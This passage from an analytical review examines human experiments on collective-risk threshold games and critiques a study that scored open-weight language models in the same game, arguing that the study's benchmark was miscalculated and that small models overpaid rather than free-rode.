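Szekely and colleagues asked whether social norms helped produce these contributions. They define a social norm as a rule that people follow provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Each day the participants guessed what their group would contribute and what its members thought one should contribute, and earned extra money for accurate guesses.

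On eight of the days, participants also said what they would contribute in four hypothetical situations. The experimenters paid them according to their answer for the situation their group turned out to be in.

| What most of the others do | What most of the others think one should do | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pay less than 50 | Pay less than 50 | 33.9 |
| Pay at least 50 | Pay less than 50 | 43.6 |
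| Pay less than 50 | Pay at least 50 | 48.7 |
| Pay at least 50 | Pay at least 50 | 51.7 |

Other people's opinions thus had a larger effect than their payments, even though opinions do not affect whether the pool reaches 300. Participants' own attitudes mattered less. Adding measures of risk preference, personality, demographics and other background factors to the statistical model raised the share of variation in contributions it explained from 31% to only 35%.

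The norms were also stronger at the higher risk. Szekely and colleagues score a norm's strength by multiplying three quantities: how far group members' expectations agree, how accurate they are, and how narrow a range of behaviour they allow. The score averaged 0.80 at the 90% risk and 0.72 at 60%, while random answers would give 0.42. The experimenters set the risk, so it must have caused the difference, apart from any effect of the order of the risk levels. It is less clear how much of the increase in contributions came through the norms, because a higher risk also gives each player a direct financial reason to contribute.

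In *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate the weight of each consideration by fitting a model to data from this experiment, a later repetition of it and two experiments with a different game. In the model, each contribution is a weighted mix of the amount that would earn the player most, the player's own view of what is right, and the two kinds of expectation. Financial gain had the smallest weight, and people's own view of what is right tended to have the largest.

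The rules of the game may explain why financial gain matters so little in such a model. At a 90% risk, a player who expects the other five to contribute 46 points each should contribute 70, to bring the pool to exactly 300. If the player expects 54 points each, the best contribution falls to 30. Few people change their contributions that much. About a quarter of the participants, whom Szekely and colleagues call "threshold-driven", contributed less when they expected others to contribute more, but the largest group, 37%, hardly reacted to expectations at all.

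### The same experiment during the pandemic

In June 2020, Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated the experiment exactly with 293 new participants from the same Spanish population. They expected the experience of Covid-19 to make people more cooperative. Overall it did not, and the success rate was 62% in 2018 and 63% in 2020. Broken down by risk and order, the rates are less alike:

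| Order of the risks | Risk | Success rate in 2018 | Success rate in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 60% | 90% | 82% | 78% |
| 90%, then 60% | 60% | 47% | 31% |
| 60%, then 90% | 60% | 49% | 62% |
| 60%, then 90% | 90% | 67% | 81% |

Groups succeeded more often at 90% risk than at 60% in both years, whichever risk they faced first. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people respond to the size of the risk. The success rate at a given risk was far less consistent. At 60% risk, it ranged from 31% to 62%, depending on the year and on what the participants had experienced before.

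Szekely and colleagues reported in 2018 that cooperation prompted by high risk persisted after the risk fell, but this finding did not replicate in 2020. In the 2018 study, participants whose risk dropped from 90% to 60% contributed 49.3 points on the first day after the drop, compared with 46.7 among people who had only played at 60%. Their contributions then declined slowly. In 2020, contributions fell at once to 45.2 points, below the 50.0 of people who had only played at 60%. Even in 2018 the persistence had little practical value, because groups whose risk had dropped reached the target no more often than groups that had only played at 60%.

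Findings about the order of the risks need particular caution. Because the experimenters reshuffled the groups every day, everyone in a session could influence everyone else, directly or through others. The two years of experiments produced thousands of group decisions but included only four separate populations. The two populations in 2018 played about three months apart. A habit that happened to spread in one population could look like an effect of the order.

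The two experiments may also help explain why groups failed in 2008. In 2020, threshold-driven participants said they would contribute about 60 points if most of the others contributed too little but believed that one should contribute at least 50. Another type, who responded mainly to others' opinions, said 63. Together these two types made up 45% of the sample, so a willingness to cover for others is common. A wish to punish low contributors is also common. On the last day of the 2018 experiment, when punishment could no longer influence behaviour in the game, participants assigned an average of 6.2 punishment points to someone who had contributed less than 50 and 2.3 to someone who had contributed exactly 50. Unwillingness to rescue a free-rider is therefore a plausible motive, and it may have been stronger in 2008, when the same six players watched one another for ten rounds.

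### Other groups, other success rates

The closest repetition of the 2008 game had a very different result. *Resource heterogeneity* kept the original rules and the 90% risk, but recruited visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73, and promised to plant trees instead of printing an advertisement. All 24 valid groups with equal endowments reached the target. If the true success rate were the same in both experiments, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

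The Barcelona groups also paid earlier than the 2008 groups. They stayed ahead of the fair-share pace of 12 euros a round from the start and stopped paying once they had reached the target, so they did not need to catch up in the last rounds. It is unclear why they gave so much early on, because the participants, the setting and the good cause all differed from those of 2008. Pooling the two experiments would give 29 successes in 34 groups, or 85%, but this would not represent the success rate in either experiment.

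Results at a 50% risk also vary, though less. Waichman and colleagues tested 21 groups with equal endowments and equal potential losses at the equivalent of a 50% risk, and 38% succeeded, compared with one in ten in the original 2008 game. This gap could easily be due to chance. Half of their players contributed exactly 2 euros in the first round, a smaller share than in the original game, perhaps because they could also choose amounts between 0, 2 and 4 euros. In Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, half of the equal groups succeeded at a 50% risk, but the computer had already made everyone contribute the fair share for three rounds.

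Waichman and colleagues also list two other experiments in which 87% and 60% of equal groups succeeded, and *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports a 90% success rate for a known target of $120. Because success rates vary this much, a single human figure such as "half of groups succeed at high risk" is a poor benchmark for other human or AI players.

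The evidence is thinnest at low risk. The experiments by Szekely, Vriens, Waichman, Tavoni and their colleagues all kept the risk at or above the pivot. Szekely and colleagues ask what would happen below it, where a norm of contributing might take hold even though it would leave everyone poorer on average.

*Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025) tested a 10% risk in a related game with 884 participants in Sweden and the Philippines. Groups of four played 20 rounds, each with a set probability of a check. If a check came when the group had contributed less than three quarters of that round's money, its members lost everything they had earned so far. Contributions did not differ significantly between a 10% and a 40% probability of a check. In additional sessions in Sweden, they were significantly higher at 70% but did not rise significantly further at 100%.

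Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson suggest that people judge probabilities by rough rules of thumb, so that 10% and 40% feel similar. But a 10% probability in each of 20 rounds gives an 88% chance of at least one check. Participants did not know how many rounds there would be, but they had good reason to treat even this condition as dangerous. Contributions also earned a 60% return for the group, as in an ordinary public-goods game, so they were not wasted when the group fell short. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether people would overpay in the standard game, where a 10% risk arises only once.

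A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments statistically, could show how success depends on risk more precisely than any single study. Martin and colleagues found 67 studies that used threshold games, but the only meta-analysis in their review is about whether preferences measured in the laboratory predict environmental behaviour. About half of the games they reviewed had fewer than 200 participants. Each group succeeds or fails as a whole, so the 180 participants in the 2008 experiment provided only 30 observations of success or failure.

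## How inequality, communication and uncertain thresholds change human success

In most of the experiments described so far, players started with equal money, knew the target and could not communicate. Other experiments change these conditions. Unequal wealth does not consistently affect whether groups succeed, though it clearly affects who pays. Messages between players seem to help, and hiding the target reduces success far more than hiding the size of the loss.

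### Rival meanings of a fair share

When endowments differ, an equal split can mean several things. In the unequal groups of *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the six players started with 20, 30, 40, 40, 50 and 60 euros, assigned at random. The target was still 120 euros and the loss probability 90%. The fair share, T/N, is still 20 euros, but that is everything the poorest player has. Each of the three rules in the middle columns below raises exactly 120 euros:

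| Starting money | Everyone pays the same | Everyone pays half | Everyone ends with the same | Most a player will pay in equilibrium (pe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 27 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 36 |
| 50 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 54 |

Equal payments are no longer an equilibrium, because the poorest player would keep nothing but could expect 2 euros by paying nothing and letting the group fail. The other two rules are equilibria. At a 50% risk, each player's limit would be half of their money, and the limits would add up to exactly 120 euros, so payments proportional to wealth would be the only successful equilibrium.

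All 26 unequal groups and all 24 equal groups reached the target. On average, the poorest players paid 71% of their money (about 14 euros) and the richest paid 47% (about 28 euros). Most participants endorsed proportional payments in a questionnaire. But among players with 60 euros, those who firmly endorsed proportional payments paid 2.60 euros a round, less than both the 3 euros the rule requires and the 3.05 euros the others paid.

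Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, found a similar pattern in 60 online groups of four. Two players in each group had £20 and two had £10, the target was £30, and the loss probability was 50%. In a third of the groups, the players who scored best on an arithmetic task got the larger sums. In another third, a lottery decided who got them, and in the rest, players knew only that one of these two methods had been used. The success rates were 75%, 75% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The source of the money had no detectable effect on how much people contributed.

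Before the game, participants said what they thought each type of player should contribute. The average answers were £7.50 for a richer player and £4.04 for a poorer one, which would have raised only about £23. Half the participants named amounts that added up to £30, but most of the others named too little. They had just answered a question about how much players needed to contribute on average, so they probably understood the arithmetic.

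In the game, players paid more than they had called fair. The poorer players paid 62% of their money and the richer ones 48%. The difference between successful and failing groups came mostly from the poorer players, who paid 68% of their money in successful groups and 40% in failing ones. A player who pays 68% of £10 keeps about £3.20, so many of the poorer players in successful groups ended up with less than the £5 they would have kept on average if nobody had paid.

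Whether the rich were free-riding depends on which rule one calls fair. In the British experiment, equal payments would have taken 75% of a poorer player's money and 37.5% of a richer player's, whereas proportional payments would have taken 50% from both. Actual payments fell between the two, as did those of the poorest and richest players in Barcelona. The rich therefore paid less than the proportional rule required and more than the equal one did. Both research teams judge payments mainly as a proportion of wealth, which is why they describe the burden on the poor as excessive.

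Tavoni and colleagues created inequality through forced contributions in the first three rounds. Everyone began with 40 euros, but in the unequal groups the computer made three players pay 4 euros in each of these rounds while the other three paid nothing. When free choice began in round 4, the pool held 36 euros, the "rich" players had 40 euros each and the "poor" had 28. The loss probability was 50%.

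If everyone then pays 2 euros a round, the rich finish with 26 euros and the poor with 14. A poor player can also expect 14 euros if nobody pays any more, so a risk-neutral poor player gains nothing from this plan. If the rich pay about 3 euros a round and the poor about 1, everybody's total contribution for the whole game comes close to the fair share of 20 euros. Successful groups did roughly this. In failing groups, the rich paid 12.83 euros in total and the poor 18.17. Afterwards, 90% of the poor but 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more once players could choose.

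Only two of the ten unequal groups reached the target, compared with five of the ten groups with equal money. A difference this large would often arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.35). The amounts collected by the groups that failed are more informative. Including the groups that could make pledges (described below), six of the eight equal groups that failed collected 70 euros or less, which suggests that they had given up and accepted the gamble. Only two of the twelve unequal groups that failed collected so little. Most of the other ten seem to have wanted to reach the target but could not settle who should pay.

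These experiments don't establish how much inequality lowers success. Every group in Barcelona succeeded, so there was no difference in success to measure, and Malthouse and colleagues had no groups with equal endowments for comparison.

### Pledges and yes-or-no messages

Letting players announce their plans should help if groups fail because nobody knows who will pay. In half of their groups, Tavoni and colleagues asked each player after round 3 for a non-binding pledge of how much they would pay over the remaining seven rounds. The screen then showed everyone's pledges and the total they would produce, so players could see whether it would reach 120 euros. Players could revise their pledges after round 7.

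| Payments in the first three rounds | Success without pledges | Success with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 groups | 7 of 10 groups |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 groups | 6 of 10 groups |

When the equal and unequal groups are combined, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without them. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11), so the statistical evidence is weaker than Tavoni and colleagues suggest when they call the effect of pledges dramatic.

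Players took the pledges seriously. In the last three rounds, the equal groups paid an average of 30 euros after pledging 29.60, and the unequal groups paid 31.80 after pledging 32.60. Players whose contributions fell further below their pledges were also less likely to be in a successful group. But the broken pledges may not have caused the failures, since a player who sees the group falling behind has good reason to abandon a pledge.

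Even much cruder messages may help. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) tested 351 students in Kunming, China, in groups of 3, 7 and 11. Each player had 40 units of money, the target was 20 units per player, and the loss probability was 50%. In about half the groups, players answered up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target or wanted the group to invest more. They then saw only how the majority had answered.

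| Players per group | Groups without and with messages | Success without messages | Success with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 and 10 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | 8 and 8 | over 30% | about 60% |
| 11 | 8 and 8 | about 10% | about 20% |

Each condition had only eight groups, so the apparent doubling of success among groups of 11 amounts to about one more successful group. The evidence for an effect is that the difference went in the same direction at all three group sizes, and that two repetitions, one in northern China and one with volunteers from 33 countries, gave similar results.

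Larger groups did worse even though each member's fair share was the same, partly because more people had to contribute. If each player were 90% likely to pay the fair share and nobody could cover another player's shortfall, a group of 3 would succeed 73% of the time and a group of 11 only 31% of the time. Real players can cover for one another, but in a large group each player also has more people to leave that to.

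Wang and colleagues sorted players by contribution into free-riders, cooperators and altruists, who gave on average about 0.8, 2 and 3 units a round. Messages seemed to work by keeping the cooperators and altruists contributing after their group had fallen behind. Among groups that missed the target, those without messages typically gave up and ended far below it, while those with messages kept trying and ended only a little short.

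That persistence cost players money, because a near miss protects nobody. Members of these groups paid more than members of groups that gave up, and gained nothing by it. At a 50% risk, players in all three group sizes also end up with the same amount on average whether their group reaches the target or nobody pays. So although more groups reached the target with messages, their players were not necessarily better off.

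### An unknown loss and an unknown target

A real group may not know how bad the disaster would be or how much it must contribute to prevent it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these two kinds of uncertainty separately and together, with ten groups of ten students in each of four versions of the game.

Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, of which the first ten cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each of the ten players 5 cents. In the basic version, if the pool held fewer than 150 chips, every player was certain to lose €15, however much they had kept. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding. The players then contributed only once.

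Suppose that the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, or 135 in all. The tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and earn that player 75 cents, for a net cost of €5.25, while contributing any less brings a loss of €15. Any player who expects the others to contribute 15 chips each should therefore do the same. But if everyone expects the others to contribute nothing, nobody should contribute. The players face a coordination problem, as they do in the standard game above the pivot.

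Now suppose the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, with every amount equally likely. The average is still €15, and even the smallest possible loss is larger than €5.25. Players still know that 150 chips are enough and 149 are not, so each player remains decisive and still has an incentive to contribute.

An unknown target changes each player's incentive because no single chip is sure to decide whether the group avoids the loss. Suppose each player stands to lose €15 and the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Each chip beyond the hundredth then lowers the probability of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to every player. With the 5-cent return added, an expensive chip brings its buyer 20 cents and costs €1, but it is worth €2 to the ten players together. The group would therefore do best to buy all 200 chips, while each player expects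 to earn more by leaving the expensive ones to others.

The cheap chips then stop being worth buying too. If nobody buys an expensive chip, the pool can hold at most 100, too few for any real chance of protection. A cheap chip therefore costs 10 cents and brings its buyer only the 5-cent return. The only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| What the players did not know | Average pledge (chips) | Average contribution (chips) | Groups that avoided the loss |
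|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| The target | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

The results fit the theory closely, except that contributions did not fall to zero when the target was unknown. More than a third of the players who didn't know the target contributed exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Four of the 20 groups collected more than 100 chips, which gave them a 7% to 20% chance of escaping the loss, but none of the four escaped it in the random draw.

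Pledges were reliable only when players knew the target. With a known target, 98% of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, a single player had broken a pledge by a wide margin. With an unknown target, players pledged slightly more but contributed only about half of what they had pledged. When the target is known and the others believe a pledge, it is in the pledger's own interest to keep it. When the target is unknown, the pledger gains by encouraging the others to contribute and then holding back.

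An unknown target does more harm when the range of possible targets is wider. If the range covered only 15 chips, each chip within it would lower the probability of the loss by one fifteenth, which is worth €1 to its buyer. With the 5-cent return added, even an expensive chip would be worth buying. A little uncertainty therefore need not bring back free-riding, but a range from 100 to 200 is far too wide to avoid it.

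### When even the odds are unknown

The 2012 experiment used a one-shot game with chips at two prices. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) returned to a design much closer to the original game, in which six players each had 40 euros and played ten rounds. Before rounds 1 and 6, players could propose a total for the group. Groups that missed the target lost 90% of their remaining money for certain. To a risk-neutral player, this is the same as a 90% chance of losing all of it.

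Ten groups knew that the target was 120 euros. Another ten knew only that it was equally likely to be any of the 13 multiples of 20 from 0 to 240 euros. If everyone else in a group pays 20 euros, how much does one player gain or lose by paying nothing instead of 20?

- If the target is known to be 120, the pool falls to 100 and the group fails. The player's payoff drops from 20 euros to 4.
- If the target is unknown, the pool again falls to 100, but the chance of having reached the target falls only from 7 in 13 to 6 in 13. The player's expected payoff rises from 11.70 euros to 20.60.

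With the unknown target, the only equilibria for risk-neutral players are pools of 0, 20 or 40 euros, although the group as a whole would do best with a pool of 100.

A third set of ten groups did not even know the odds. One participant, sent to another room, distributed 52 balls among the 13 amounts however they liked, without knowing what the balls were for. At the end of the session, one of these balls was drawn to set the target. Economists call unknown odds ambiguity, as opposed to risk, where the odds are known.

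All ten groups that knew the target reached it, and seven of them paid exactly 120 euros. Two of the groups that knew only the odds collected at least 120 euros, and none of the groups that faced ambiguity did. For the 20 groups that did not know the target, 120 euros is only a hypothetical standard, because their target was drawn after the game.

It is also a misleading standard for the groups that knew the odds. They collected 101.40 euros on average, almost exactly the 100 that would have been best for them, whereas the equilibrium analysis predicts free-riding. Individual groups ranged from 58 to 122 euros. Under ambiguity, the average was 83 euros and the range was 26 to 118. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is especially harmful. Ambiguity plausibly lowers contributions, but with ten groups in each condition and such large variation among them, the difference in averages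 could be due to chance.

The first round mattered more when the target was unknown. The group that paid 26 euros in total had paid 6 in the first round, and the one that paid 118 had paid 14. Across the groups that faced risk or ambiguity, those that paid more in the first round also tended to pay more afterwards. Among groups that knew the target, the pattern reversed because those that started slowly caught up. When asked about fairness after the game, 40% of the players who had faced ambiguity said they had paid less than planned because others had paid little, compared with 3% of those who knew the target.

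### A risk that contributions cannot remove

People may also face dangers unrelated to the common project, such as losing a job while deciding whether to pay for the levee. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025) added such a danger to the game in an experiment with 312 participants, mostly students, in Bonn. The rules again matched the original game, except that groups missing the target were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money. Players could not communicate.

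In one version, each group also faced a 20% chance of losing all its remaining money even if it had reached the target. This lowered the average value of success, so another version multiplied the remaining money by 1.25 to compensate.

| Version | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| No background risk | 15 of 17 |
| 20% background risk | 15 of 17 |
| 20% background risk, with compensation | 17 of 18 |

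Luo and colleagues found no decline in contributions when players faced background risk. They had expected this risk to make people more cautious and therefore less willing to contribute, since a contribution is a gamble on what the others will do. In the first round, groups facing background risk contributed more than groups without it, about 13 tokens compared with 11.

The equilibrium conditions make this result less surprising. A 20% chance of losing everything multiplies the expected payoff by 0.8 whether the player pays or not, so the comparison between the two stays the same. A player will still pay up to 36 of the 40 tokens to prevent failure. The comparison also stays the same for a risk-averse player with the utility function used earlier, as long as the coefficient of risk aversion is below 1. A background risk that took a fixed sum, or affected only some members of a group, might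 have a different effect.

Groups in Bonn and the known-target groups of Dannenberg and colleagues succeeded much more often than the 2008 groups. Leaving out the versions with background risk, 25 of 27 groups succeeded when failure meant a certain loss of 90%, compared with five of ten when it meant a 90% chance of losing everything. This may be because people often gamble to avoid a certain loss, and the 2008 rules left failing groups with a lottery they might still win. Ordinary risk aversion would produce the opposite result, because a cautious person prefers a certain 4 euros to a 10% chance of 40. The experiments also differ in when and where they took place, so this explanation is a guess.

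### Checking the 50–60% benchmark

Evaluations of language models have used a human benchmark of success in 50–60% of trials "under high risk", citing the 2008 experiment by Milinski and colleagues and the 2011 experiment by Tavoni and colleagues. Only the 50% figure fits that description, since five of the ten groups that faced a 90% risk in 2008 reached the target.

Tavoni and colleagues tested all 40 of their groups at a loss probability of 50%, not at a high risk. Only one of ten groups had succeeded at that probability in 2008. The 60% success rate matches both their unequal groups with pledges, of which six of ten succeeded, and their equal groups with and without pledges combined, of which 12 of 20 succeeded. Either way, it includes groups whose members could announce their plans. In every group, the computer had already put 36 of the 120 euros into the pool before anyone could choose.

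The range therefore combines results from groups that faced a 90% risk without communication and groups that faced a 50% risk with considerable help. If models play all ten rounds freely and exchange no messages, the 2008 results alone are a closer human comparison.

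## Scoring language models by their distance from the fair share

Researchers can score a language model without comparing it to humans by working out from the rules how much each player should contribute, then measuring how far the model departs from that amount. Kumar and colleagues did this with 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models are small by current standards, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They left out the leading commercial models, partly because they used two of them as judges in a second experiment and didn't want either to grade its own output.

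Each model played the collective-risk game and five others:

- In the weakest-link game, players choose an effort level from 0 to 10, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest level anyone chose.
- In the common-pool game, players take up to ten tokens each from a shared pool. The experimenter triples what remains and divides it equally.
- A second common-pool game also lets players pay to punish those who took too much.
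- In the O-ring game, workers pay for what they draw from a shared pool, and a team produces nothing if any member draws nothing.
- In the public-goods game, players divide ten tokens between themselves, their own group and everybody.

### Ten players and a target of 100

In the collective-risk version, ten players are split into two groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every player receives ten tokens, decides how many to contribute and saves the rest. If the ten players together contribute at least 100 tokens by the end, everyone keeps their savings. Otherwise there is a 50% chance that everyone loses all their savings. The two groups share one target, so the division doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

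The prompt calls the game a "Collective-Risk Social Dilemma (Climate Game)" and gives the rules in a few lines. It ends by describing the challenge as contributing enough together without "sacrificing too much individually", but doesn't specify how to weigh these two aims. A status message gives the total contributed so far and the number of tokens still missing. In the last round, it also repeats the 50% risk. The model replies with one whole number and no explanation.

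Because the running total is displayed, a model that contributes to a full pool is very unlikely to have added up the earlier contributions incorrectly. That mistake was possible in the experiments by Huynh and colleagues.

### Recalculating the benchmark

Kumar and colleagues measure a model's play by its average contribution per player per round, which they place on a scale from 0 (the Pareto optimum) to 1 (the Nash equilibrium). For the collective-risk game, they set the Nash equilibrium at a contribution of zero and the Pareto optimum at about 1.25 tokens.

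The second figure, 1.25, doesn't match the rules. With ten players and ten rounds, the fair share is 100/(10 × 10) = 1 token per round. With eight players it would be 100/(8 × 10) = 1.25, so the benchmark is probably left over from an earlier eight-player design. In the appendix, one prompt also mentions "7 other participants" and another "all 8 players", though both belong to games that had ten players by default.

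Ten players who follow it raise 125 tokens, a quarter more than they need. The study also varied the number of players from 6 to 20. If the target stayed at 100, the fair share would have ranged from about 1.67 tokens per round with 6 players to 0.5 with 20, so no single benchmark could fit every version.

The game also requires far smaller contributions from its players than the 2008 original did. Reaching the target is worthwhile at any risk above 10%, according to the pivot formula, T/(Ne) = 100/(10 × 100).

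| | 2008 game at 50% risk | Ten-player game at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment over the whole game | 40 | 100 |
| Fair share over the whole game | 20 | 10 |
| Fair share as a part of the endowment | 50% | 10% |
| Pivot risk | 50% | 10% |
| Payoff if all pay the fair share | 20 | 90 |
| Expected payoff if nobody pays | 20 | 50 |

Reaching the target is thus worth an average of 40 tokens to each player here, whereas it was worth nothing in the 2008 game at the same risk. It is still an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because a lone contributor would have to give up all 100 tokens to reach the target. But just three players could protect all ten by contributing 34, 33 and 33 tokens, and each of the three would keep at least 66 instead of an expected 50.

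Paying the fair share also doesn't require much trust. It is the better choice if the other nine players have at least a one-in-nine chance of raising 90 tokens rather than falling hopelessly short. In the 2008 game, a one-in-nine chance was enough only when the risk was 90%.

Kumar and colleagues describe paying nothing as the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the safer of two equilibria for a player who is unsure what the others will do. Whether this is right depends on the form that uncertainty takes. If the other nine players are equally likely to succeed or fail as a group, paying 10 tokens yields 67.5 on average and paying nothing yields 50. If instead each of the nine tosses a coin to decide between paying 10 and paying nothing, all nine will pay in only one game out of 512 on average, so paying nothing is better.

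Failure in this game would therefore be a clearer sign of poor play than failure in the 2008 game at the same risk. For the same reason, human success rates in the 2008 game are not a suitable benchmark for this one.

### Too little or too much?

On a scale where 1 means contributing nothing, the collective-risk game has a baseline score of 0.833 in the regression that Kumar and colleagues fitted to all six games. In the study's first version, which appeared in April 2026 with 35 models, the baseline was 0.853, the highest of the six games. A reader could easily conclude from these scores that the models were free-riding.

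The contributions in the appendix suggest the opposite. Three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 1B, contributed between 8.7 and 9.8 of their ten tokens per round. Three larger ones, OLMo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, contributed between 1.0 and 2.1. All six averaged at least the true fair share of 1.0.

How can a model that gives away nearly everything score close to the free-riding end? Kumar and colleagues give no formula for contributions above the benchmark. The obvious choice is the distance from the benchmark in either direction, as a fraction of the distance between the two ends:

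d = |c − 1.25| / 1.25

where c is the average contribution per round. On this formula, contributions of 0.21 and 2.29 tokens both score 0.83. Ten players who pay the first amount raise 21 tokens and miss the target, while ten who pay the second raise 229.

A contribution of 9.8 would score almost 7. The scores seem to scatter too little around the regression's predictions for values like that (the residual standard deviation is about 0.23), so Kumar and colleagues probably capped the score at 1. Under that assumption, the scale works like this:

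| Average contribution per round | Total raised by ten players | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 1.25 | 125 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 210 | 0.68 |
| 2.5 or more | 250 or more | 1 |

A score of 1 can mean that a model paid nothing or at least twice the benchmark. Players who pay exactly what the target requires score worse than players who pay a quarter more. The high baseline score is therefore not evidence of free-riding. For the small models named in the appendix, the distance comes entirely from overpayment.

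Ten players who average 8.7 tokens per round contribute 870 over the ten rounds, far more than the threshold of 100. At most 700 of these can come from the last seven rounds, so the pool must have passed the threshold by the end of round 3, and players contributed at least 570 tokens after the outcome was settled. They end with an average of 13 tokens each, compared with 90 under equal sharing and an expected 50 from contributing nothing.

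Generosity is an unlikely explanation, because the same small models chose close to 10 both in the weakest-link game, where 10 is the most cooperative choice, and in the common-pool game, where it is the greediest. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models do not distinguish between the games and default to extreme choices.

The prompt may have encouraged this. Under the general template for decisions, players' total allocation "must equal exactly" their ten-token endowment. This rule makes sense in the public-goods game, where players divide the tokens three ways. If it also appeared in the collective-risk game, where players reply with a single number, a model that took it literally would contribute all ten. Kumar and colleagues found that rewording the prompt made no difference to the scores, but the two wordings they describe differ mainly in tone, so that check might not have exposed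 the problem.

### Size, thinking and theory of mind

Kumar and colleagues also estimated how a model's score varies with its size, whether it is a "thinking" variant that reasons in writing before answering, and whether it is prompted to consider what the other players believe and intend (theory-of-mind prompting). A negative coefficient means a score closer to the Pareto end.

| Predictor | First version (35 models) | Current version (41 models) |
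|---|---|---|
| Model size (per unit of log size) | −0.051 | −0.058 |
| Thinking variant | +0.029 | +0.021 |
| Theory-of-mind prompting | −0.038 | −0.035 |

If the logarithm is to base 10, as in the study's other regression, a model ten times as large scores 0.058 closer to the Pareto end. (The text of the current version still gives the old figure of 0.051.) Larger models are thus somewhat closer to the benchmarks, but this does not mean that they contribute more. In the collective-risk game, the larger models named in the appendix are closer because they contribute much less. In the weakest-link game, they chose efforts between 6.1 and 9.5, which were farther from the optimum of 10 than the small models' efforts. The regression uses a single coefficient for all six games, which averages these opposite effects.

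Thinking variants scored slightly farther from the Pareto end, but in the current version the 95% interval for this effect includes zero. Huynh and colleagues cite a finding that reasoning models free-ride more in public-goods games, and this result is weak evidence either way.

The effect of theory-of-mind prompting is statistically clearer but small, about 3.5% of the scale's full range. This figure is also an average over the six games. When a model contributes more than the benchmark, moving toward it means contributing less.

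### From game scores to teamwork

The study mainly aimed to find out whether cheap games can predict how well models work together on real tasks. In the second experiment, four teams of two or three agents analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report. One team prepared the data, and the others built a model, evaluated it and wrote the text. The teams shared a budget of $0.50 to $10, and every reply and tool use cost money. Agents received a warning to finish quickly when 30% of the budget was left.

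A commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini, rated each report for accuracy (whether it found the true patterns in the data), quality (whether its methods were sound) and completeness (whether it had all seven required sections). Kumar and colleagues then regressed these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the models' behaviour in all six games. They controlled for model size, performance on standard tests and the conditions of each run. The coefficients for the collective-risk game give the change in a rating that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's average contribution:

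| Rating | Current version | 95% interval | Two-stage check | First version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.002 | 0.001 to 0.003 | +0.002 | 0.000 |
| Quality | +0.013 | 0.010 to 0.015 | +0.009 | +0.012 |
| Completeness | −0.023 | −0.027 to −0.019 | −0.015 | −0.004 |

The two-stage check estimates each model's behaviour from the games alone, so that the ratings of the reports cannot influence the estimate.

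These effects are tiny. If the 0-to-1 scale converts directly from the judge's five-point scale, quality rose by about 0.05 points and completeness fell by about 0.1. When two human experts rated 50 of the reports, the judge's ratings differed from theirs by 0.7 to 0.8 points on average. In the first version, scoring one standard deviation higher on an instruction-following test was associated with a quality rating 0.098 higher on the 0-to-1 scale, about eight times the effect of the collective-risk game.

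The negative coefficient for completeness is the largest of the three. A model that keeps paying into a full pool is not responding to the state of the game, and it might also fail to respond to a warning that the budget is running out. This is only a guess, and the coefficient may be too unstable to need an explanation.

The predictor is also the raw average contribution rather than the distance from the fair share. A linear regression treats a step from 0 to 1 token, which turns certain failure into success, the same as a step from 8 to 9, which is wasted. With average contributions as high as 9.8, much of the variation is between models that contribute roughly enough and models that contribute many times more than needed. The coefficients therefore can't show whether models that free-ride in the game also let their teammates down.

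The narrow intervals are also not very reliable. Each model has only one collective-risk score, so the 3,473 experimental conditions contain only 41 different values of that score. The regression equation in the first version has no separate term for other, unmeasured differences between models, so it treats many runs of the same model as if they were independent evidence.

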